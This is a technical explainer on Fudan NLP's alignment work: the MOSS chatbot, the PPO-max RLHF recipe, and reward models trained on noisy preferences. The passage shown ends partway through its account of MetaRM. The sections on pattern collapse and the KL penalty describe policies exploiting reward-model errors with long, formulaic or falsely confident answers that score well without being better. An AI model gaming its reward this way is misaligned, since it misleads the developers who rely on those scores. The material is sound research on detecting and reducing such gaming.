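# Fudan NLP's work on alignment: MOSS-RLHF, reward models and agent safety

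## MOSS and how it was aligned

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word or fragment of a word (a "token") in a text. That ability alone does not make it answer a question, admit ignorance or refuse to help with a crime. Alignment is further training to make the model behave as its users and developers want. A central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a learned measure of human preference. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, but did not publish the details of the training. Other research groups, including FudanNLP, the natural language processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai, had to work them out.

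### Two teams and a misleading name

FudanNLP's first contribution was a chatbot, MOSS, which went online on 20 February 2023. Xipeng Qiu, a professor in Fudan's School of Computer Science, led its developers, according to Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like bot MOSS to be open source in mid-April* (2023). The launch drew so much attention that the server crashed, according to Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot has potential for enterprise application* (2023). Sun, Zhang and colleagues published the full scientific account a year later in *MOSS* (2024).

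Tao Gui and Qi Zhang led a different project, on the reinforcement learning stage of alignment. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) presented its results that July, with Gui and Zhang among the corresponding authors. Xuanjing Huang and Qiu are authors on both projects' papers.

The Gui–Zhang project's code and models are named MOSS-RLHF, but the models are not versions of MOSS. The project's code page, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), lists training code, English and Chinese reward models, and an English chat model before and after reinforcement learning. All of these models have 7 billion parameters and start from either Meta's LLaMA-7B or OpenChineseLLaMA, a LLaMA-7B further trained on Chinese text. MOSS has 16 billion parameters and a different base model.

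The name "MOSS-RLHF" probably comes from a plan to add the team's training recipe, PPO-max, to MOSS. *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Jiqizhixin, announced that the team would do this later and release the result under that name. The 2024 paper on MOSS uses a different method, and the reinforcement learning run it includes for comparison follows OpenAI's published objective rather than PPO-max. Results for MOSS-RLHF are therefore not results for MOSS.

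### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers collect example conversations and train the model to imitate the assistant's side of them. The resulting SFT model can hold a conversation, but it has been trained only to imitate good answers, not to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

That lesson comes from comparisons. A judge reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one, which yields a preference pair. From many such pairs the developers train a reward model: a language model whose final layer they replace with one that outputs a single number, the score of the response. For each pair, Sun and colleagues trained theirs to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

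−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores of the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. One can read the σ term as the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would pick the chosen response. If both responses get the same score, the estimate is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is two points ahead, the estimate rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training thus raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and does so most strongly for pairs that the model has in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it. It therefore gives a score meaning only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

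In the reinforcement learning stage, the SFT model becomes the policy, the model being trained. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, attributes PPO's dominance in early large systems to this control over drift. It lists heavy computation among PPO's limitations, because the policy has to write new responses repeatedly and another model has to estimate how good each state of the conversation is.

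Even when each update is limited, many small updates can move a policy far from where it started. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and it is reliable only on text like its training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This KL penalty grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. According to Zheng and colleagues, it preserves some variety in what the policy writes and keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model learned. In the PPO run on MOSS, the penalty was 0.02 times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the SFT model's. A response that had become a thousand times as likely would lose about 0.14 points. Developers choose the coefficient, which determines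 how strongly the policy is penalised for departing from the SFT model.

Human judges are slow and expensive, and by 2023 researchers had begun to replace them with strong language models, either to label preference pairs for training or to compare finished models. Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside human annotators to compare models. GPT-4 and the annotators broadly agreed on which models were better, but GPT-4 rated more comparisons on harmful prompts as ties and rated the improvement in helpfulness as larger. This is decent support for using GPT-4 to rank models, but weaker support for drawing conclusions from the size of the gap between them. Qiu's team used GPT-4 to label training data.

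### Conversations without human writers

Qiu's team could not afford to pay people to write or rate conversations on the scale that OpenAI had. It started from an existing model, CodeGen-16B, and had computing power from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The team produced the base model by training CodeGen-16B on English, Chinese and code for two months on 128 Nvidia A100 chips. It relied on OpenAI's models for almost everything after that.

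Sun and colleagues wrote 188 seed prompts by hand, in English and Chinese. Some were requests for help with a task, and others tested honesty, which mainly meant whether the assistant knew facts about itself, such as its name and developer. The team showed samples of these prompts to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and asked for more like them, until they had over a million. The new prompts tended to differ too much from the originals, so for the first 50 rounds the team drew its examples only from the handwritten set. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to be harmless, which made it hard to get hostile prompts from it, such as questions about how to rob a bank. The team instead used about 39,000 prompts that people had written for the AI company Anthropic to provoke bad behaviour from its models.

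The same OpenAI model then wrote both sides of the conversations. Its instructions described MOSS as born in Shanghai, detailed in its replies, inclined to use lists, always polite, and ready to refuse unethical requests with an explanation. Fine-tuning on these dialogues produced a first chatbot, which the team built mainly to find out what people would ask.

The team collected about 100,000 usable prompts through the public version. Just over half were open questions of fact or explanation, and 13.5% concerned code. The team picked about 10,000 of the prompts as new seeds, based on frequency and difficulty, and repeated the process using the newer gpt-3.5-turbo to generate the conversations. It trained MOSS-SFT on the resulting set of about 1.1 million conversations.

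The new data matches real use only loosely, although Sun and colleagues present it as a match. Text generation and role-play made up about 12% of what users typed, while writing and role-play account for 55% of the training conversations. Open questions, the most common kind of user input, have no category of their own in the training set. Harmlessness accounts for 7% of the conversations and honesty for 1%.

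Although those shares are small, the safety data seems to have had an effect. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model to write offensive continuations, MOSS-SFT had the lowest toxicity of five models, including the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier RLHF model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it scored higher than Alpaca-13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA, even though MOSS's base model was far behind LLaMA. MOSS-SFT's good results come partly from imitating the output of models that OpenAI had already aligned.

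The team also compared MOSS-SFT with other chatbots on 1,200 real user prompts held out from training. MOSS-SFT won roughly 70% of the time against the first MOSS chatbot and a Chinese version of Alpaca. Against gpt-3.5-turbo, it won 26.86%, tied 31.89% and lost 41.25%. This was a respectable result in 2023 for a university model trained on gpt-3.5-turbo's output, and it left room for improvement through preference training.

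### GPT-4 as the source of preferences

For that stage the team generated another 113,000 conversations and removed the assistant's last reply from each. Six models then each wrote a replacement: gpt-3.5-turbo, MOSS-SFT, and four older OpenAI models of varying quality. GPT-4 picked the better response in each of the 15 possible pairs per conversation, making about 1.7 million comparisons in all. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on these comparisons. It agreed with GPT-4 on 96.6% of the pairs held out for validation.

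The figure is high because the task was easy, as Sun and colleagues point out. Text-ada-001, an older model, wrote far worse replies than gpt-3.5-turbo, and a reward model can get most such pairs right by noticing fluency or completeness. It could even learn to recognise which system wrote a reply without judging the content. The team chose to pair replies from different models because, when it had tried pairs from a single model, even gpt-3.5-turbo had trouble telling which was better. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect in their own reward models, which were more accurate on their Chinese data, where most pairs had one clearly worse response, than on English data, where the two were often of similar quality.

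The easy pairs are a problem because the team then used the reward model for a harder task. The 96.6% accuracy measures how well it separates replies from different systems. The team used it to grade replies in the fine-tuning data, which gpt-3.5-turbo had written, so it had to separate better and worse replies from a single system, the kind of comparison the team had found too hard to label. It also had to rank replies to different prompts against one another, although the pairwise loss doesn't set a common zero point across prompts. Some of its ability on the easier task may well carry over, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how much.

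The released models may have been trained in yet another way. In the model card for OpenMOSS's *moss-moon-003-sft*, the MOSS team describes preference data with about 180,000 conversation contexts and responses from MOSS-SFT itself rather than from six systems. The details above come from the 2024 paper and may not apply to every model with the MOSS name.

### Preference-aware training

The standard next step after training a reward model was PPO, but Sun and colleagues objected that it is hard to tune and needs several additional models in memory. Their alternative, preference-aware training, converts the reward model's scores into text and uses ordinary fine-tuning.

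The team drew 100,000 conversations at random from the fine-tuning data and scored the last reply in each with the reward model. It sorted the conversations by score into six groups, labelled 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. It then placed each conversation's label before the last reply as a quality tag and fine-tuned MOSS-SFT for two passes through this data. The model learned to predict the text that follows a prompt and a given tag. In the finished model, the software always inserts the tag for 100 before the reply, so the model generates the sort of text that followed that tag in training.

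Preference-aware training can make use of poor replies. Plain fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate them, whereas this method uses them as examples of replies that earn a low grade. Sun and colleagues relate the idea to hindsight experience replay, a technique from robotics research that treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever it did achieve. The drawback is that the model learns only from replies that already exist. Under PPO, the policy writes new responses and gets a score for each, so it can find answers that aren't in the training set and can be penalized for its own recurring faults.

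To test whether the less resource-intensive method performed worse than PPO, the team also trained a PPO version of MOSS with the same prompts and reward model. Both versions did better than MOSS-SFT on the 1,200 user prompts, though neither won on more than 42% of them. Compared with each other, they performed about equally, with wins, ties and losses each between 31% and 36%.

This was a good trade-off for a laboratory short of computing power, but it is weak evidence about the two methods in general. The paper has only one PPO configuration, trained for one pass through the prompts. Sun and colleagues note that PPO is sensitive to its settings, so a draw with this run does not show how a well-tuned one would have compared. The paper also has no control model with the same extra fine-tuning but no tags, and no test of what happens when the software requests level 0, so the contribution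 of the tags remains unclear. Sun and colleagues do not say who judged the comparisons. If GPT-4 did, the same model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, which would have given both versions an advantage over MOSS-SFT that human judges might not have given them.

Qiu's team now works as OpenMOSS, a research group under the Shanghai Innovation Institution with close ties to Fudan. Its newer releases go beyond text to include models for audio, speech and video.

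## The 2023 report on stable PPO training

Qiu's team avoided PPO partly because it is hard to tune, while the Gui–Zhang team worked on the tuning problem itself. Zheng and colleagues ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter models under many settings to find out why runs fail and which adjustments prevent failure. They concluded that a long run stays stable only with some constraint on the policy, and that the KL penalty is the most dependable constraint.

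### One training step

PPO for language models keeps four models in memory. Training updates the policy and the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The reward model and the reference model, a copy of the SFT model, stay fixed. In these experiments, the critic began as a copy of the reward model.

Each step begins with a batch of 128 prompts. The policy answers them, and the reward model gives each finished response one score. The KL penalty, however, applies to every token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: the software estimates the penalty from log-probabilities and adds the score at the last token only. The reward at token t is then

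r_t = −η × [log π(y_t) − log π_SFT(y_t)], plus the score if t is the last token

Here π(y_t) is the policy's probability for the token given everything before it, π_SFT(y_t) is the SFT model's, and η is the penalty coefficient.

A four-token response might have log-ratios of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 and a score of 1.2. A log-ratio of 0.2 means that the policy gives the token about 22% more probability than the SFT model does. The log-ratios add up to 1.0. With Zheng and colleagues' coefficient of 0.05, the total reward is 1.2 − 0.05 × 1.0 = 1.15. With 0.001, the value Anthropic had used, it is 1.199. The difference is small here but grows with length. For a 300-token response with the same average log-ratio, the penalty would be 3.75 with the larger coefficient and 0.075 with the smaller one.

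The total doesn't show which tokens deserve the credit. PPO therefore computes an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better it was than the critic expected. The calculation starts from a one-step difference:

δ_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t

V_t is the critic's prediction, just before token t, of the reward still to come. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards; with γ = 1 they count in full. Relying on δ_t alone means trusting the critic's next prediction, which may be wrong. Adding up the actual rewards to the end of the response avoids that problem, but the sum varies a lot from one response to the next. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is a compromise:

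A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step difference, and setting it to 1 gives the full sum of rewards minus the critic's prediction. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9 in most experiments.

In the four-token example, suppose that γ is 1 and that the critic's predictions before the four tokens are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0. The second token looks like a mistake, since the prediction drops after it and δ_2 is −0.205. But the rest of the response goes better than expected, and δ_3 and δ_4 are 0.28 and 0.185. GAE gives the second token −0.205 + 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.81 × 0.185, or about +0.20, so PPO makes the token more likely.

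The policy's update multiplies each advantage by a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops increasing once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by 20%, or that of a token with a negative advantage has fallen by 20%. Clipping limits the policy's drift from the version that generated the current responses, while the KL penalty limits its drift from the SFT model.

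Finally, the critic's update reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The updated policy then answers the next batch of prompts.

### The reward models and their blind spots

Zheng and colleagues trained the English reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference pairs. They used 160,000 pairs for training, 118,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. They took 1,000 of another 8,500 pairs for testing and used the rest for validation. For the Chinese model, they hired annotators, who labelled 31,000 pairs on helpfulness and 8,000 on harmlessness. They used 30,000 of these 39,000 pairs for training, 3,000 for testing and 6,000 for validation.

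The training loss combined the pairwise loss with an imitation term meant to teach the reward model to reproduce the chosen response as well as score it. The printed formula gives this term the wrong sign. It adds the log-likelihood of the chosen response to a loss that training minimizes, which would make that response less likely. Subtracting the term corrects the error.

The reward model's accuracy on the validation pairs almost stopped improving after 200 of the 1,000 training steps, but PPO gave poor results when the team used the 200-step model. Zheng and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model, a problem that later benchmarks have tried to address. They gave no figures for the failed runs.

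The report examines the Chinese test pairs where the reward model's scores differed most from the annotators' choices. In these pairs, the model had given the higher score to a much longer response, often one with invented facts. In English, it gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information and high scores to confident falsehoods, such as a description of kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, as a porridge.

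### Pattern collapse

A policy can exploit such errors. In the team's plain PPO runs, the reward kept rising and the training losses stabilized, but human and GPT-4 evaluations showed no matching improvement. The policy had learned fixed patterns that scored well without giving better answers, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. On held-out prompts, the distribution of rewards kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail after the collapse.

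The reward can't expose this problem, because the reward model's errors are what the policy is exploiting. The losses are no better, since they show only that the optimization is proceeding smoothly. Zheng and colleagues recommend watching three properties of the policy's output instead:

- Response length rises, because the collapsed policy writes long answers to everything.
- Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token, falls as the phrasing becomes fixed.
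- KL divergence from the SFT model rises as the policy moves into text on which the reward model is unreliable.

These measures can give a warning before anyone pays for human evaluation, but they can also give false alarms. Length and perplexity shifted early even in the runs that later proved stable, which the team attributes to a possible bias in the reward model.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarization, reports the same failure in two runs with 1-billion-parameter models. Both runs reached unusually high rewards, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the text had no spaces between words. The KL divergence was about 50 in one run and 85 in the other, high enough to indicate a problem. Both runs used a KL penalty, PPO-max's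 main safeguard, with a coefficient of 0.05, so the penalty doesn't work at every scale and with every reward model.

### Which adjustments helped

Zheng and colleagues first tried adjusting the rewards. Reward scaling, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of earlier ones, made little difference. Normalizing and clipping, which also subtracts the mean and then cuts off values beyond a set limit, worked better. This steadied training for a while, but with a limit of 0.3 the warning measures kept drifting, a sign that collapse would come later. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect, but its limit was harder to choose. Combining it with clipping the critic's values caused conflicts, so the team advises against mixing many such adjustments.

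The KL penalty kept longer runs stable. With a coefficient of 0.05, the policy's responses improved while its token probabilities stayed close to the SFT model's. Larger coefficients reduced both drift and reward. Anthropic had reported no significant effect from the penalty, but its coefficient was fifty times smaller.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens, could also keep training stable, but a 10% change in its clipping threshold was enough to make a run fail. Changing PPO's own clipping range had little effect and did not stabilize training as well as the KL penalty did. The team also tried measuring updates against the SFT model instead of the policy's recent version. Combined with the KL penalty, this made training more stable but the final policy worse.

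A policy that began PPO without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lost much of its language ability during training. The critic could start from either the reward model or the SFT model with similar results. Training the critic alone before updating the policy made early training more stable.

PPO-max combines the following settings:

- Normalize and clip rewards, using their past mean and variance.
- Subtract a KL penalty at each token.
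- Start the critic from the reward model and train it alone before PPO begins.
- Limit the overall size of each gradient update.
- Keep only a small buffer of past responses.
- Clip the critic's loss.
- Add a next-token prediction loss on pretraining text, to preserve what the model knew before RLHF.

PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. The evidence for its individual parts is weaker, because the team compared them on a subset of the data and judged them mostly by training curves. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for stability rather than the best final performance, so their experiments are more useful for preventing failed runs than for getting the best answers from a model.

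### Results against the SFT models and ChatGPT

Human judges compared the PPO-max models with the SFT models on prompts held out from training. On the English harmlessness prompts, they preferred the PPO-max model's response 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The margin on helpfulness was much narrower, at 44% to 30%. The Chinese model also improved on both measures. In one published example, the SFT model supplied a scheme for defrauding elderly people, while the PPO-max model refused.

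The results in the 2023 report are too weak to support its introduction's claim of "comparable alignment performance with ChatGPT". The comparison with gpt-3.5-turbo covered only harmlessness prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO-max cut the English model's losses from 45% to 24% and the Chinese model's from 37% to 29%, but Zheng and colleagues write that their models still lag behind ChatGPT.

Training also lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a test of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Adding pretraining data recovered part of the drop. The PPO-max recipe includes that data, but the chart of these results shows PPO-max and the version with pretraining data separately. The PPO-max model in the test was therefore apparently trained without it.

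The team published its code and models in July 2023. According to *MOSS-RLHF*, the team withheld the Chinese SFT model, and the ablations had used an SFT model built on OpenChineseLLaMA, so outsiders could run the method but not repeat those experiments exactly. A version of the report titled *Delve into PPO* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) appeared at a NeurIPS workshop on instruction tuning and won its best paper award.

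### Independent tests and simpler rivals

Later experiments suggest that how much these adjustments help depends heavily on the task. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) added three changes to a basic PPO set-up in turn: normalized advantages, larger batches, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. On HH-RLHF dialogue, the average score from an outside reward model rose only from 0.706 to 0.718. On introductory programming problems, the share solved within five attempts rose from 18.0% to 44.4%. The SFT model solved 38.6%, so basic PPO had made it much worse. Zheng and colleagues tested their adjustments only on dialogue, where such differences can be hard to see.

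Huang and colleagues got a less favourable result for reward normalization. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation led to shorter summaries, which the judge preferred less often. The difference in length may partly explain the judge's preference.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids most of these choices. It needs no separate reward model, critic or newly written responses, and trains the policy on preference pairs with this loss:

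−log σ(β log[π(y_chosen)/π_SFT(y_chosen)] − β log[π(y_rejected)/π_SFT(y_rejected)])

DPO's loss has the same form as the reward model's, but uses a scaled log-ratio in place of the score. Training raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the SFT model as the baseline. Its weakness is that the data doesn't constrain the probabilities of responses outside it. In a small artificial test in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23.

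In that study's dialogue comparison, GPT-4 rated PPO's responses better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%. The gap was far larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, where PPO solved 22.4%, the SFT model 15.2% and DPO none. But PPO's reward there came from running the programs against test cases, so the result is little evidence of how PPO performs with a learned reward model. For ordinary chat, DPO's responses are somewhat worse, but its procedure is much simpler.

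Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's sampling and clipping but drops the critic. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses earn 1 and two earn 0, every token in the successful responses gets an advantage of +1 and every token in the failed ones gets −1. Dropping the critic saves memory and avoids the difficulty of training one, but GRPO no longer distinguishes good tokens from bad ones within a response.

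Researchers continued to disagree about settings after GRPO. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retested common adjustments in one framework and found that the effects of most depended on the model, data and type of reward. On average across six mathematics benchmarks, they beat GRPO with a simple combination of PPO's clipped loss without a critic, a different way of normalizing advantages, and equal weight for every token. They describe advantage normalization as standard and cite the 2023 report for it, although Zheng and colleagues preferred to adjust the rewards. Without a critic, the two approaches are nearly equivalent.

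### How much of the advice survives

Developers still use a KL penalty when the reward comes from a learned model. OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, uses a coefficient of 0.01 in its main PPO example and normalizes rewards. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* defaults to 0.05 and leaves reward normalization off. It also records KL divergence and entropy during training, in line with the 2023 advice. According to its debugging tips, the reward after the KL penalty should keep going up, but this also happens in a pattern collapse.

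Many developers have weakened or dropped the penalty for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The penalty was originally meant to keep the policy near its starting point so that it wouldn't exploit errors in a learned reward model. A program that checks answers has fewer errors to exploit, so there is less need for the penalty.

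It is now in doubt whether the penalty prevents policies from exploiting a learned reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a test of coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, in which one language model provided the reward and a stronger one checked the results. The policies exploited the model that provided the reward to a similar degree at every setting. The penalty may thus limit drift, as Zheng and colleagues found, without improving the answers. The group's 2024 report on reward models describes stable PPO without the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), keeping the penalty but periodically resetting its reference model to the current policy worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time.

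The report's advice on the critic has held up less well. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that PPO fails on long chains of reasoning when the critic starts from a reward model and GAE uses its usual settings. Zheng and colleagues had noticed that a reward model scores finished responses while a critic has to evaluate unfinished ones, and they trained the critic separately to try to fix this mismatch. OpenRLHF still uses PPO with a critic by default but lists several methods without one, and Hugging Face now keeps its PPO trainer among its experimental features.

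The Fudan group has since moved to a method without a critic. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Gui, Zhang, Huang and Rui Zheng, the first author of the 2023 report, starts from GRPO and studies training on responses from older versions of the policy. Reusing these responses saves computation but can make training collapse. Xi and colleagues trace part of the problem to PPO's fixed clipping range. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% probability can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Updates that would encourage unusual but useful choices therefore often have no effect, and the policy becomes steadily less varied.

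BAPO adjusts both clipping limits during training until tokens with positive advantages supply at least 40% of the training signal. Its objective has no KL term. The 2023 report found that the clipping range hardly matters because PPO-max learns from recent responses, whose probability ratios stay near 1, so clipping rarely comes into play. BAPO also learns from older responses, which produce larger ratios and make clipping more important.

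On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 87.1% after further training with BAPO and 84.6% after further training with GRPO. On AIME 2025, the corresponding scores were 78.1%, 80.0% and 78.8%. BAPO's advantage over GRPO was less than one problem on each test, though its training curves were also steadier.

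## Reward models trained on noisy preferences

PPO-max limits how far a policy can exploit errors in its reward model. The group's next report, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), tried to reduce the errors themselves by addressing two of their sources. People often disagree about which response is better, so many preference labels are wrong or arbitrary. The policy also changes during training, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from.

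### How far to trust a label

Judges in preference studies agree with one another only about 63% to 73% of the time. The pairwise loss still treats every label as certain, so mislabelled pairs can cause some of the largest updates to the reward model.

To find doubtful labels without collecting new ones, the group trained ten reward models on the same pairs, each in a different random order. It then subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score under each model. The mean of the ten gaps is the pair's preference strength, and their standard deviation shows how much the models differ. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, published a revised account of this work in November 2024. Both papers give three examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data:

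| Request | Labelled as chosen | Labelled as rejected | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | A remark that this is a tough one | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| An outdoor running routine | A question about the kind of running | A question about the kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | A refusal | An address, with a warning that it may be out of date | 9.16 | 0.99 |

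The first label looks like a mistake, the second pair has no obvious winner, and the third label is clearly right.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean preference strength, even though the ten models had trained on those labels. The group had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, sorted them by preference strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the lowest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the highest. A strongly negative value therefore probably indicates a wrong label, but a label with a value just below zero is about as likely to be right as wrong, so the 25% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

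GPT-4 is an imperfect check on the reward models because they may share biases, for example toward long and fluent answers. The ten reward models can also make the same mistakes, since they differ only in the order of their training data, so a small standard deviation in their scores does not show that the mean is right.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation pairs, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. The remaining tenths all produced useful models, but the best model did not come from the highest tenth. The model trained on that tenth had a training loss that fell quickly while its validation loss rose, a sign that it was overfitting to obvious contrasts.

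### Flipping, smoothing and margins

The simplest remedy is to reverse the labels with the lowest preference strength. For the pair about studying, a gap of −5.86 gives a loss of about 5.86, and reversing the label cuts it to 0.003. A model trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest preference strength, with the labels reversed, did about as well as one trained on ordinary data. These pairs evidently contain usable information, but reversing labels requires a cut-off, and when preference strength is near zero, a reversed label is no more reliable than the original.

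Label smoothing treats each label as probably rather than certainly right. With d as the gap between the chosen and the rejected score, the loss becomes

−(1 − α) log σ(d) − α log σ(−d)

The ordinary loss always falls as the gap between scores widens, so a model can keep reducing it by making its scores more extreme. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, and rises beyond it. Smoothing limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't correct it, because the loss is still lowest when the model scores the wrong response higher.

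The adaptive margin is meant to teach the reward model to separate clear pairs more widely than close ones. Both papers print its loss as

−[log σ(d) − μ]

where μ is the pair's preference strength. As printed, the margin would do nothing. It is a fixed number outside the logarithm, so it changes the value of the loss but not the gradient, and training would proceed exactly as before. Meta's Llama 2, which the group cites as the precedent, has the margin inside:

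−log σ(d − μ)

A pair with a gap of 3 and a margin of 3 then has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.05, so training keeps pushing its scores apart. The group's runs with and without the margin gave different curves, so its code presumably uses the second form. Even this form keeps learning from wrong labels, though for the pair about studying, the negative margin roughly halves the push in the wrong direction.

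Wang, Zheng and colleagues combined the remedies by replacing each label with the probability σ(μ). The pair about studying gets a label of 0.003, the pair about running 0.50 and the pair about the address 0.9999. The loss is lowest when the new model's gap equals μ, so the method in effect trains one reward model to reproduce the average of ten earlier ones. Swapping the two responses in a pair at this stage would change the sign of μ but leave the loss the same. The human label therefore matters only through its effect on the ten models, and any bias those models share passes to the new one.

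### What cleaner labels did for PPO

On HH-RLHF, the ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then clearly fell, while the models trained with flipped or soft labels stayed steady. At its peak, the ordinary model scored higher than the others on the original validation labels, but not on labels that GPT-4 had checked. Some of its measured accuracy therefore came from predicting the annotators' mistakes.

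*Part II* then ran PPO without a KL penalty, the safeguard the 2023 report had relied on most. Training was stable with the denoised reward models and unstable with the ordinary one. This is good evidence that the penalty had partly been compensating for errors in the reward model, but weaker evidence that developers can do without it, and the group kept a KL coefficient of 0.05 in other experiments in the same report.

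The policies' answers improved clearly on harmlessness but only slightly on helpfulness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-2-7B. They had GPT-4-turbo compare each method with ordinary RLHF on 100 prompts per category. The table gives wins, ties and losses:

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 |
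| Margin | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
| Flipped labels and margin | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 67 / 8 / 25 |
| Soft labels | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 |

Correcting the labels accounted for most of the improvement on harmlessness, perhaps because labels for harmful prompts are especially noisy. On summarization, which used a less noisy OpenAI dataset, the margin helped more than flipping labels. The differences on helpfulness are small enough to be due to chance.

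Soft labels also raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, from 5.82 to 6.32. On the harder Arena-Hard set, the score rose from 50.0 to 55.3, but the average answer grew from 338 to 386 tokens. Judges of such tests tend to favour longer answers, so length may account for part of that gain.

### When the policy's responses change

A reward model trained on correct labels can still score new responses incorrectly. *Part II* first tried contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent similar inputs similarly and different inputs differently. The group added a contrastive term to the pairwise loss and applied it either to the representations of the two responses or to the difference between them, so that the reward model would register finer distinctions and generalize better. The term adds no new judgements about which response is better, so it can sharpen distinctions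 whether or not they matter.

The second method, which the group also published separately as *MetaRM* (2024), uses unlabelled responses from the current policy. Each update has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt and compute J, a quantity that grows as their scores move apart.
2. Take a trial step that widens these gaps, from the parameters θ to θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary pairwise loss L on the labelled pairs, using θ′.
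4. Apply that gradient to the original parameters θ and discard θ′.

For a small trial step, a first-order expansion shows what this adds to ordinary training:

∇L(θ′) ≈ ∇L(θ) + ηH∇J(θ)

H is the Hessian of L, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss gradient changes with the parameters. Both papers interpret the extra term through the dot product of ∇L and ∇J. Under this interpretation, MetaRM learns more from a labelled pair when the parameter changes that lower the pair's loss are similar to those that widen the new gaps.

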